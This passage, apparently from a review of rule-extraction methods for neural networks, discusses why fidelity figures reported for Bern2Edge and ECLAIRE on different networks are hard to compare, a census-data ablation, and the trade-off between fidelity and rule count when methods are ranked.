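Recent papers often compare their results with figures from earlier publications, but fidelity is especially hard to compare this way. On the telescope data, *Bern2Edge* reports fidelity 2.4 points higher than ECLAIRE's, but each figure measures agreement with a different network. A network with a simple decision boundary is easier to match, so the difference may reflect the networks more than the extraction methods. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same trained network and the same test inputs.

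*Bern2Edge* tests whether imitating a larger network is enough to explain its short rule sets. Networks trained on census data without this imitation still produced only 24 to 46 rules with an accuracy of 82.9–84.2%. This supports the paper's claim that the short rule sets come mainly from the shape of the activation functions.

*A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* ranks extraction methods automatically on several measures. Any such ranking has to weigh the measures against each other. If one method gives 95% fidelity with 200 rules and another gives 90% with ten, their order depends on how many extra rules are acceptable for each additional point of fidelity. An auditor and a loan applicant would probably set different limits.
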